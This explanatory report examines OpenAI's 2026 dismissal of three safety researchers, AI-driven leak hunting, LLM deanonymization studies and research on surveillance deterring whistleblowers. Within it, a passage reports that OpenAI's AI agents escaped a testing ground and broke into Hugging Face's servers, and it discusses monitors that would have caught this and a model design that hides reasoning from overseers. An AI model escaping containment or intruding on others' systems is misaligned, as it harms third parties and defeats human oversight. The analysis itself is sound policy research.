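In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company or mentioning the ban. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the clause and had never used it to take back anyone's shares, and OpenAI released most former employees from the ban. In June eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. It called for an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent experts, and protection for staff who go public after other channels fail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they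 offered few details, which could mean that the agreements were working or that there was little to reveal.

In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. The complaint prompted a US senator to write to Altman in August. According to Longterm Wiki, the senator asked for records of changes to the agreements and of employees' requests to make disclosures.

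The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

### From the Astra article to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and that METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's own investigation and that Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

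On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning steps less visible to people. Safety researchers had reason to worry, because they read those steps to catch a model that is planning something harmful. Competitors also had reason to be interested in the design. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak of its designs and set out to find the source.

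Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that in September OpenAI's security team called Wang, Korbak and Balesni into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team then asked to see their chats on Signal, an app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. It found that some of the three had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, reportedly using disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its model designs.

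An unlocked phone can reveal much more than the call and text records that the Supreme Court's investigators asked for, including the content of messages to a lawyer, a reporter or a regulator. Encryption does not protect those messages once the phone is unlocked. A whistleblower who kept sensitive messages off the employer's network can still expose them by handing over an unlocked phone in a meeting, whether or not the law allows the employer to insist. It is unclear whether the three felt free to refuse.

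Sources differ on when OpenAI dismissed the three. Free Press Journal gives 1 October, but Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) gives that as the date The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. The dismissals took place that week, possibly a day or two earlier. In its first statement, quoted by Forlini, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

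### The researchers' reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies: its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They wrote that terminations "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling OpenAI's open culture. They urged the company to keep its most advanced models open to close monitoring and to honour its promise to place external safety auditors within the organisation.

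Each also gave a separate explanation on social media, and the three explanations don't describe the same offence.

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, in speech and never in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Wang** said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never finished the job.
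- **Balesni** blamed a conflict between safety and OpenAI's near-term interests as a corporation. The joint letter said that Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Some of the accounts are also easier to check than others. Wang's could be checked against her request to the IT department and the log of who opened the executive's mailbox, both of which OpenAI should have. The request, if it exists, would support her explanation of why she still had access, but it would not show whether she read emails unrelated to recruiting. As in Tripp's case, an employer could reasonably argue that valid access does not excuse unauthorised use.

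Korbak's account is harder to test without knowing what OpenAI had authorised him to tell METR. A technical contact has to discuss confidential matters with an auditor, but could still tell the auditor more than the company had agreed to. Balesni's account is also hard to test. Removing sensitive details shows some care, but an employee and the company may disagree about what is sensitive, as Aschenbrenner and OpenAI did over his document.

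OpenAI dismissed Korbak about a month after METR's report, so the dismissal cannot have affected what METR learned for that report, but it could affect the next one. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors much less access. Even if OpenAI's agreement with METR stays the same, other staff may now answer auditors' questions more cautiously, and auditors cannot easily notice what staff leave out.

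### OpenAI's position

OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, but did not specify them. It also did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, although Korbak says the company gave METR as the reason.

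An employer has decent reasons to say so little. Describing the leaked information could spread it further, and publicly accusing named people can lead to a defamation suit, as happened in Tripp's case. But OpenAI could identify the rules it relied on without revealing secrets.

Press reports also differ slightly on what the secrets were. Free Press Journal refers to model designs, while *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Both would interest a competitor, and neither is obviously evidence of wrongdoing, though a model's design can matter a great deal for safety.

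The investigation also seems to have changed direction. It began as a search for the source of a press leak, and the three deny being that source. The reasons they report for their dismissals concern an auditor, a mailbox and outside safety groups. OpenAI may have more evidence about the article than it has made public. If it doesn't, it dismissed three people in a leak investigation that failed to find the leaker.

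### What disappearing messages prove

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. OpenAI had invited both Redwood and METR in for six days after the Hugging Face breach, so it had approved some contact with Greenblatt's employer, although it isn't clear that the Signal chats were part of that work. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

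The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. A leaker would want to delete the evidence, but many careful people use the same setting for ordinary conversations. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators think there is a 10% chance that an employee leaked, and that 60% of leakers and 30% of comparable innocent employees use disappearing messages. Finding the setting would raise the chance of guilt to only about 18%. The setting would have to be much rarer among innocent people to justify a dismissal by itself.

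OpenAI could also object to the setting because a company under official investigation has to preserve relevant records. In late September and early October, both the Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general were looking into OpenAI. If staff discussed company business in self-deleting messages, they might have broken a record-keeping rule, whatever the messages contained. OpenAI has not said publicly that it relied on such a rule.

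The deletion hurts both sides. If the chats were harmless, the three can't easily use them to clear their names.

### Whether the three were whistleblowers

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the three had shared. Nolan quotes him as saying that existing law protects whistleblowers in California only if they report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

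His last point is debatable. An outside safety group may understand a technical danger much better than a police officer or a general regulator. But such groups have no legal duty to keep a secret, and a company can hardly plan its security if every employee can choose which outsiders to trust. A channel to named, vetted experts would address much of this objection, and the "Right to Warn" letter had asked for something close to that.

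If the three are telling the truth, the legal question may not matter, because people who shared nothing confidential with outsiders don't need a law that protects such sharing. Their better claim would be based on what they did inside OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had campaigned there to keep AI systems visible and open to scrutiny. That campaign doesn't show which side is right, because it gave the three a motive to leak concerns about Astra and gave OpenAI's managers a motive to want them gone.

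### The letter from House Democrats

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led a letter from dozens of members of Congress asking OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer, about security lapses. On 2 September, he called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" and said the company had not released the logs the members had requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. According to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models,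 and the members wanted the pause to continue until independent oversight was in place.

The letter from members of Congress contained 11 groups of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. It did not legally require a reply, and it is unclear whether OpenAI answered. California's attorney general also issued OpenAI a legally binding subpoena around 1 October. The subpoena concerns cybersecurity incidents and risks from the company's models, so it may or may not cover the reasons for the dismissals.

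Citing The New York Times, the members wrote in the new letter that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August answer to Casar did not mention these warnings. On the day of the new letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors, run on a replay of the breach, had raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead, which suggests that the two employees' concern was valid. An episode like this lowers *p*, the chance that a report works, for anyone considering an internal complaint.

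### The recording device in the conference room

OpenAI had reason to fear spying by its own staff. On 30 September, the day before the first report of the dismissals, it found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News as *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device* (2026), the device was the size of a thumb, had a microphone and was wrapped in toilet paper. Compton and Casiano (2026) reported in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* that OpenAI used the room for highly confidential meetings on research, product plans and business opportunities.

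On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Investigators had found a similar device in his bag. The FBI also alleged that he had spent about a month up to 16 September asking an AI assistant about meeting-room calendars and equipment. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to identify him. It reportedly also has a chatbot that searches staff messages for the source of a leak. The company found no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

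The case for espionage has since weakened. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held without bail after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding nothing new to support the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Alfozan faces up to five years in prison if convicted of installing the device.

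The dates don't support the explanation that alarm at OpenAI led to the dismissals, although Free Press Journal placed them after Alfozan's arrest. OpenAI asked to see the researchers' phones in September, but someone installed the device around 28 September and OpenAI found it two days later. The discovery could at most have made executives less patient in the last days before the dismissals. It is better evidence that OpenAI's general worry about insiders was reasonable.

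The two cases also involve different kinds of evidence. A chat with an outside safety researcher has many more innocent explanations than a hidden microphone does, whoever put it there.

### Telling a security dismissal from retaliation

A dismissal looks more like ordinary security if the person disclosed something plainly secret, broke a clear rule, and was dismissed as anyone else would have been. It looks more like retaliation if colleagues did the same without punishment, if the person had just embarrassed a manager, or if that manager made the decision. The Barclays case shows why the manager's role matters, since Staley was trying to identify the author of a complaint about himself. Written reasons and a chance to answer them make it harder for an employer to change its explanation later, though they don't prove that a dismissal is fair.

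| Fact that would help | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Wang, Korbak and Balesni, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they disclosed | He has described the document, but neither side has published it | Not public; press reports mention model designs and infrastructure |
| Who received it | Three outside researchers, unnamed | Reports name Greenblatt, but the three deny sharing anything confidential |
| Which rule they broke | He says OpenAI objected to one line about its planning | OpenAI refers to "clear policies" without identifying them |
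| Whether they had permission | He says such sharing was normal | Korbak and Wang say their jobs gave them the contact or access |
| How OpenAI treated others who did the same | Not public | Not public |
| Whether they had raised concerns first | Yes, by his account, in a memo to the board | Yes, reportedly, in an internal campaign |
| Who took the decision, and whether the concerns were about them | Not public | Not public; Korbak says the head of safety told him |
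| Whether they received written reasons | Not public | Korbak says he did not |

How OpenAI treated other employees would probably be the most informative of these facts, and the company could disclose it without naming anyone. It could state how many staff it found using disappearing messages with outside researchers, or keeping access to a mailbox they no longer needed, and how many of them it dismissed. The three would have much less reason to call their treatment retaliation if OpenAI dismissed nearly all of these staff. If it dismissed only people who had campaigned on safety, its statement that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns would be hard to believe.

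## Language models that search staff messages for the source of a leak

In February 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security team uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the team gives it to the chatbot, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The chatbot suggests possible sources by finding files or channels that contain the published information and showing who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. Stephanie Palazzolo, who wrote the original story, added that the tool compares articles with access logs.

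The story relies on one unnamed person. Nobody has confirmed that the tool ever identified a leaker, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI used it in the dismissals of autumn 2026. The story is technically plausible, though, because OpenAI's engineers had recently presented an internal agent that answers questions using Slack messages and Google Docs. The Decoder pointed out that such an agent could be used to look for the source of a leak.

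### From an article to a list of names

A leak investigation is fairly easy when investigators know exactly what leaked. Tesla's team, for example, could look up who had retrieved the figures that Tripp gave to a reporter. Finding the source is harder when the reporter has paraphrased the information. Suppose a reporter writes that a company "postponed a safety test to meet a launch date", based on a staff message that reads "let's run the evals after we ship". A keyword search would miss the message because they share no important words, but a language model can recognise that both describe the same event.

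Investigators can then compare access lists. Suppose an article contains three facts, each from a different file that 500 of 5,000 employees could open. If access to one file had nothing to do with access to the others, only about five people (5,000 × 0.1³) could open all three. In practice, teams share files, so the overlap would usually be larger.

This method goes wrong if the reporter had several sources. The short list might omit three people who each passed on one fact, and include someone who said nothing but whose job gives them access to everything.

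Language models also make it cheap to read messages in bulk. If 5,000 employees each send 50 messages a day and a person needs ten seconds to read one, an employer would need about 87 full-time readers to keep up. Few employers would pay for that, so most staff messages were private in practice, even where the employer had the right to read them. A model can read them all and condense one employee's year of messages into a page on whom they talk to, what they complain about and when they work. Such a summary might clear a suspect, for example by showing that they first heard of a plan after the article about it appeared, but it might also make an ordinary unhappy employee look suspicious.

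### Identifying the writer of an anonymous text

Comparing writing styles is little use for finding the source of a news article, because the reporter wrote it. It is a bigger threat to people who send anonymous letters, including complaints to a company's own hotline. Barclays tried to trace the postage on the "John Q. Public" letter, and an employer today could also ask a language model who wrote it.

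In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested a similar task by asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote each of 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. None of the reviews had ever been public. The model received one review at a time, with no web access and no writing samples for comparison, and named the right reviewer for 55% of them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it a list of 3,672 possible reviewers, similar to an employer's staff directory, raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

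The result depends heavily on how much the writer has published. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and for none by people it rated as unknown. Most employees of a bank or a factory have published little, so this method would rarely identify them. Staff at AI companies who write papers and blog posts are much more likely to be identified.

An employer also has years of each employee's emails, which the models in this study were not given. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined a language model with statistical measures of style to identify who wrote news articles, and the method did particularly well when it had a database to draw on. Staff emails might serve as such a database, though neither study tested workplace complaints.

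Rewording a letter with AI gives some protection. In a smaller set of private reviews, Desai and colleagues found that rewriting cut two models' accuracy at identifying the author from about 41% to 15%. Rewriting short stories reduced accuracy much less. If a letter includes a fact that only three people knew, that fact can still narrow the search to them, however the letter is worded.

Language models can also identify the people behind anonymous online accounts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew, removed names and links from the profiles, and had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator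 might need hours. These users had openly linked their accounts to their real names, so a careful whistleblower would probably be harder to find.

### Tests on simulated employees

Companies rarely share records of real insider threats, so researchers usually invent the data. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) generated 385 computer log messages, four of which contained signs of a threat. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both now well out of date, caught all four in each of three runs. But Sonnet also flagged about 10% of the harmless messages and GPT-4o about 44%, so only about 9% of Sonnet's alarms and 2% of GPT-4o's were correct. In a second set of 385 messages with no threats at all, Sonnet flagged 45 and GPT-4o flagged 177. An employer who used such a tool would probably get some suspects even if there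 were no insider threat.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) is a more realistic test that simulates a firm with 51 days of Slack messages, emails and login records. All ten newer models tested found the firm's two problem employees. In the period before any wrongdoing began, most of the models flagged one innocent employee out of 48, but one model flagged 39.

The models did worse with "Chris", an employee whose account the attacker had taken over after a deceptive phone call. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him. The other eight treated him as a suspect, although the records showed him working normally from his usual devices on the same day.

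In this test, a model succeeds by flagging "Tasha", the disgruntled employee, who writes passive-aggressive messages, reads other departments' work tickets and is active at odd hours, but sends no data outside the firm. This is worrying for whistleblowers, because someone quietly checking whether their company had hidden a failed safety test might behave in much the same way. "Jax", who does steal data, keeps his messages deliberately neutral, and two models failed to notice this.

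Scores also depend a lot on the data. Flynt cites research in which existing detection methods averaged 0.99 out of 1 on CERT, the field's standard dataset, but 0.83 on a newer simulation. Data from a real company is messier than either, so a vendor's accuracy figure is weak evidence of how a product will perform there.

### How often a flagged person is the leaker

Suppose a tool flags 95% of leakers and 1% of innocent people, which would be very good by the standard of these tests. A company runs it on all 5,000 staff, one of whom is the leaker. On average it will flag 0.95 leakers and about 50 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is the leaker is

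0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01 × 4,999) ≈ 2%.

If the company knows that only 40 people had opened the leaked document, and runs the tool on them alone, the chance is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01 × 39) ≈ 71%.

The tool is equally accurate in both cases, and the results differ because of the access log. If the tool instead flagged one innocent person in 48, as most of Flynt's models did, the 71% would fall to 54%.

Even at 71%, about three in ten flagged people are innocent, and the figure assumes that the leaker is one of the 40. If the leaker read the document over a colleague's shoulder, everyone the tool flags is innocent. Investigators can also count the same evidence twice. If the tool flags people partly because they opened the document, narrowing the search to those who opened it helps less than calculated.

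The calculation also leaves out people who reported the matter lawfully. Suppose one of the 40 leaked the document to a reporter and another sent it to a regulator. Both may have copied the file and discussed it with worried colleagues, so the tool could well flag both. The employer's search for the leaker would then also have exposed the person who went to the regulator.

### Workplace chatbots as a record

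Employers can increasingly see what staff type into AI tools as well as what they write to each other. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a product from the security firm NordLayer that shows an employer its staff's AI tools, prompts and agents in one place. Employers have a sensible reason to buy it, because employees can accidentally leak customer data by pasting it into an unapproved chatbot.

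Approved AI tools also keep records. Illingworth (2026) explains in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that Microsoft's Purview software logs every interaction with Copilot, the company's AI assistant. It copies the prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. OpenAI's business tools also log prompts and responses. Illingworth knew of no employer that had disciplined someone for what they typed into such a tool.

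Prompts have already become evidence in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room. He allegedly asked OpenAI's internal assistant about meeting rooms, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026). OpenAI had not told Fortune whether his questions raised any alarm before staff found the device.

It is unclear how much OpenAI's models helped to identify the employee accused of placing a recording device, because cameras had recorded him near the room on ten days in September. A newly installed camera later filmed him checking behind the television, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026).

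An honest employee could leave a similar trail of prompts. A question to a chatbot can reveal much more than the legal searches that the Supreme Court's investigators checked, because people tend to explain their situation to get a useful answer. An employee who asked the office assistant to disguise the style of an anonymous letter could leave the original draft in the employer's records.

### AI searches of US officials' messages

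In April 2025 Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using AI to search staff communications, including Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. Two people described these conversations and a third gave a similar account, but Reuters could not confirm that the monitoring had taken place. The EPA later said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency and was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. It did not directly say whether it was monitoring staff.

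One manager reportedly warned employees, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." The warning could keep people quiet whether or not the software existed. The privacy group EPIC (2025) began investigating the reports about the EPA and similar ones about the Department of Veterans Affairs.

The intelligence agencies' efforts focused more on leaks. GovExec (2025) reported that in March 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said it would look for leakers on the top-secret version of Intelink, a network that analysts and spies use to share information. That July, The Washington Post reported on a broader plan, in which a team set up by Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, had asked the CIA, the National Security Agency and others for emails and chat logs so that AI tools could screen them for employees opposed to Trump's agenda. According to Marcus, in *Tulsi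 Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails*, the team had not succeeded by then, and a spokesperson for Gabbard disputed the Post's report.

ODNI's *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)*, the official description of the team, lists both "rooting out" politicisation and exposing unauthorised disclosures of classified intelligence. An analyst who had complained to Congress would have had trouble telling which of the two was the reason for a search of their messages. In a letter published by Rep. Lofgren's office, members of Congress asked the acting inspector general about the reported plans.

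The Post's sources also worried that a single collection of the agencies' messages would be a "treasure trove" for foreign spies. Meta had a milder version of this problem with the AI programme it halted in June 2026. *אופס* (2026), from the Israeli news site Walla, reported that the private conversations and staff evaluations the programme had collected became accessible to all employees.

Gabbard wound the team down in February 2026 and said it had always been temporary. Two sources blamed missteps, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* (2026). They said the team had wrongly linked a federal security worker to pipe bombs planted in Washington on the eve of the Capitol riot. ODNI denied any mistake and said it had a legal duty to pass on a whistleblower's allegation. Reuters did not attribute the episode to AI, but a false match by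 a language model could cause similar harm.

### Fewer people need to know about a search

Leaders who want to find the source of a leak have usually needed helpers, and at HP and Tesla some of those helpers objected or told others about the search. With a language model, one person with access to the right systems could do much of the searching and reading that used to take a team.

In the earlier example, adding three investigators to the five people who knew a secret cut the chance that everyone stayed silent from 33% to 17%. If a language model lets one investigator do the work of three, the chance is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If a leader runs the search alone, the chance is 33% again.

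A model might refuse to help, but neither a leader nor a whistleblower could count on that. Desai and colleagues found that even the models that refused most often did so for under 2% of documents through the standard interface for programmers. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 14 through the standard interface. How often the same model complies can therefore depend heavily on the setup, and a company that builds its own model has a lot of control over that setup.

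Engineers would still have to connect the tool to staff email, but they wouldn't need to know who was being searched for or why. Personnel staff and lawyers would normally be involved in a dismissal and could ask how the suspect had been identified, but they might see only the messages that the person running the search had selected.

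## Studies of whether surveillance stops people from reporting

Very little research directly measures whether surveillance stops people from reporting wrongdoing. Nobody appears to have published the ideal experiment, which would randomly assign some employees to closer monitoring and count how many in each group reported real misconduct. Studies of actual reports have mostly left out monitoring, while those that vary monitoring have mostly measured other behavior, such as what people read online or whether they cheat at a task. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from both kinds of study.

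### Interviews with journalists, lawyers and monitored workers

Human Rights Watch's *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), a joint project with the American Civil Liberties Union, looked at what happened after Snowden revealed the scale of US government surveillance. The researchers interviewed 92 people, including 46 journalists, 42 lawyers and five current or former senior officials. The journalists, most of whom had covered intelligence, national security or law enforcement, said officials had become substantially less willing to talk to them, even about unclassified matters. Many said they were publishing fewer stories as a result. Some lawyers had started using disposable phones or travelling to see clients in person. They also described colleagues who were reluctant to take certain cases, though most of the lawyers interviewed seemed determined to carry on.

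Most of the evidence about frightened sources comes second-hand from the journalists. It could understate the effect, because journalists cannot notice sources who never call. It could also overstate it, because journalists have a professional interest in the subject and the two organisations were campaigning for limits on surveillance. The government was also prosecuting more leakers and setting up the Insider Threat Program at the time, and Human Rights Watch treats both as part of the same problem. An official who stopped returning calls in 2013 may have been more afraid of prosecution than of having their phone records collected.

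*It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) covers more ordinary workplaces. Workers said they were unsure what their employers recorded. An operations manager at a construction company tracked its vehicles by GPS without telling the staff, because she thought knowing would make them anxious. If they did not know, the tracking could not have deterred anyone from driving to a regulator's office, but it would have recorded the trip. The workers' complaints were mainly about discipline and productivity scores, so the study provides little evidence about whistleblowing.

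### Why federal employees stay silent

The largest surveys of actual reporting come from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. Its *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares a 1992 survey of more than 13,000 employees with a 2010 survey of more than 40,000. Both samples were random, and 58% of those the board approached in 2010 replied.

In 2010, 11% of respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency, or had direct evidence of it, in the previous year. Of these, 35% did not report it. A third told their immediate supervisor, 5% told an inspector general and 0.6% told the news media. About 43% of those who reported said that others had identified them as the source. About 36% of those identified, or roughly 15% of everyone who reported, said they had faced reprisal or a threat of it. The people who did not report may have kept quiet because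 they faced a higher risk.

The board also asked all respondents what would affect their decision if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow. Among the concerns they expected to matter to at least some extent were:

- whether they had enough proof (74%);
- whether the matter was serious enough (58%);
- a belief that nothing would be done to stop it (54%);
- the possibility of suspension, demotion or dismissal (37%).

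The board concluded from answers like these that employees cared more about whether a report would work than about what would happen to them. One figure behind this conclusion is probably a misprint. The board's chart shows only 62% saying that protection from reprisal would be important in encouraging them to report. But the detailed answers to that question add up to 77%, while the answers to similar questions add up to about 100%. The share answering "somewhat important" appears as 2.5%, compared with 23.8% in 1992. If the correct share was 25.6%, the answers would add up to 100% and the 62% would become about 85%. That would put protection from reprisal above confidentiality (80%) and fairly close to having the problem corrected (90%). The list of concerns still supports the board's conclusion, but fear seems to matter more than its summary suggests.

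The published questions do not mention monitoring, and the survey took place a year before Obama ordered the Insider Threat Program. Later surveys cover the years when the programme was growing. According to Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023), the share of federal employees who perceived retaliation against whistleblowers rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016, then fell to 6.5% in 2021. Agencies kept monitoring classified networks after 2016, so monitoring alone cannot explain the rise and fall.

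Treatment of people identified as the source of a report has also varied. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 1980 survey, 55% of these people thought nothing had happened to them as a result, according to the board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984). The figure was 37% in 1992 and 44% in 2010.

### Surveys of AI company staff

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares in the company.

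These answers suggest that AI staff worry a lot about *C*, what a reporter stands to lose. They provide little evidence about *q*, the chance that the employer identifies the reporter, because everyone in a meeting can see who is speaking. The question was also so broad that the 82% would include someone who let an exaggerated accuracy figure pass in a meeting as well as someone who hid a serious danger.

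AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about barriers to speaking up and the channels people use. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results. It advises people not to answer on a work device or network, and nobody has to name their employer. This makes it safer to take part but harder to exclude impostors, so AIWI includes trivia questions that only an insider should be able to answer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, which might worry a cautious employee.

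For now, the other evidence from these companies comes from interviews. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* draws on conversations with current and former staff, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it, rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* attributes engineers' inaction to workplace culture, including how teams raise concerns and who is responsible for dealing with them. Surveillance may add to these problems, but neither source presents it as the main one.

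The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote that the dismissals were chilling the company's open culture. That is plausible, but no before-and-after survey of OpenAI staff exists to test it.

### Reading and speaking online

The best-known evidence of a chilling effect concerns people reading Wikipedia. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney compared traffic to 48 articles related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when the press revealed the US government's PRISM surveillance programme. He chose the articles using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security had said it monitored. The Washington Times (2016) reported that traffic to them fell by nearly 30%. The longer-term trend also changed, so readers did not just return once the story left the news.

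Penney's study is a natural experiment, which compares behaviour before and after an event that nobody arranged for the study. Its weakness is that other events may also have affected behaviour. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, in which case some decline was likely anyway. Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* also pointed out that many other factors influence what people do online, and quoted Penney's description of his result as "a possible chill".

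If Penney is right, some people avoided encyclopaedia articles that were harmless and legal to read, although they were very unlikely to get into trouble for reading them. Reporting an employer is much riskier, which suggests that surveillance could deter it more. But reporting also matters much more to the person doing it. Readers lose little by skipping an article, and may skip it for a reason that would not stop them from reporting a danger to life.

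In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) reminded a randomly chosen group of her 255 participants that the government monitors online activity. She then showed all the participants an invented Facebook post about US air strikes against Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it, share it or like it. The reminder's effect was clearest among people who thought the surveillance was justified. They became less willing to give their opinion when they believed that most others disagreed with them.

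Employees who accept monitoring as reasonable security might therefore be the ones it most discourages from speaking up, at least when they think their colleagues disagree with them. This extrapolates far beyond the study, in which participants were considering a Facebook post, their jobs were not at risk and the government was doing the monitoring. But someone who suspects their company of falsifying a safety test may well be the only person in the office who does.

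### Monitored workers who break more rules

Workplace experiments study a setting closer to that of would-be whistleblowers, but the behaviour they measure is less like reporting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 independent samples with about 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance (a correlation of −0.01) and a small increase in stress (0.11). Squaring the stress correlation suggests that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

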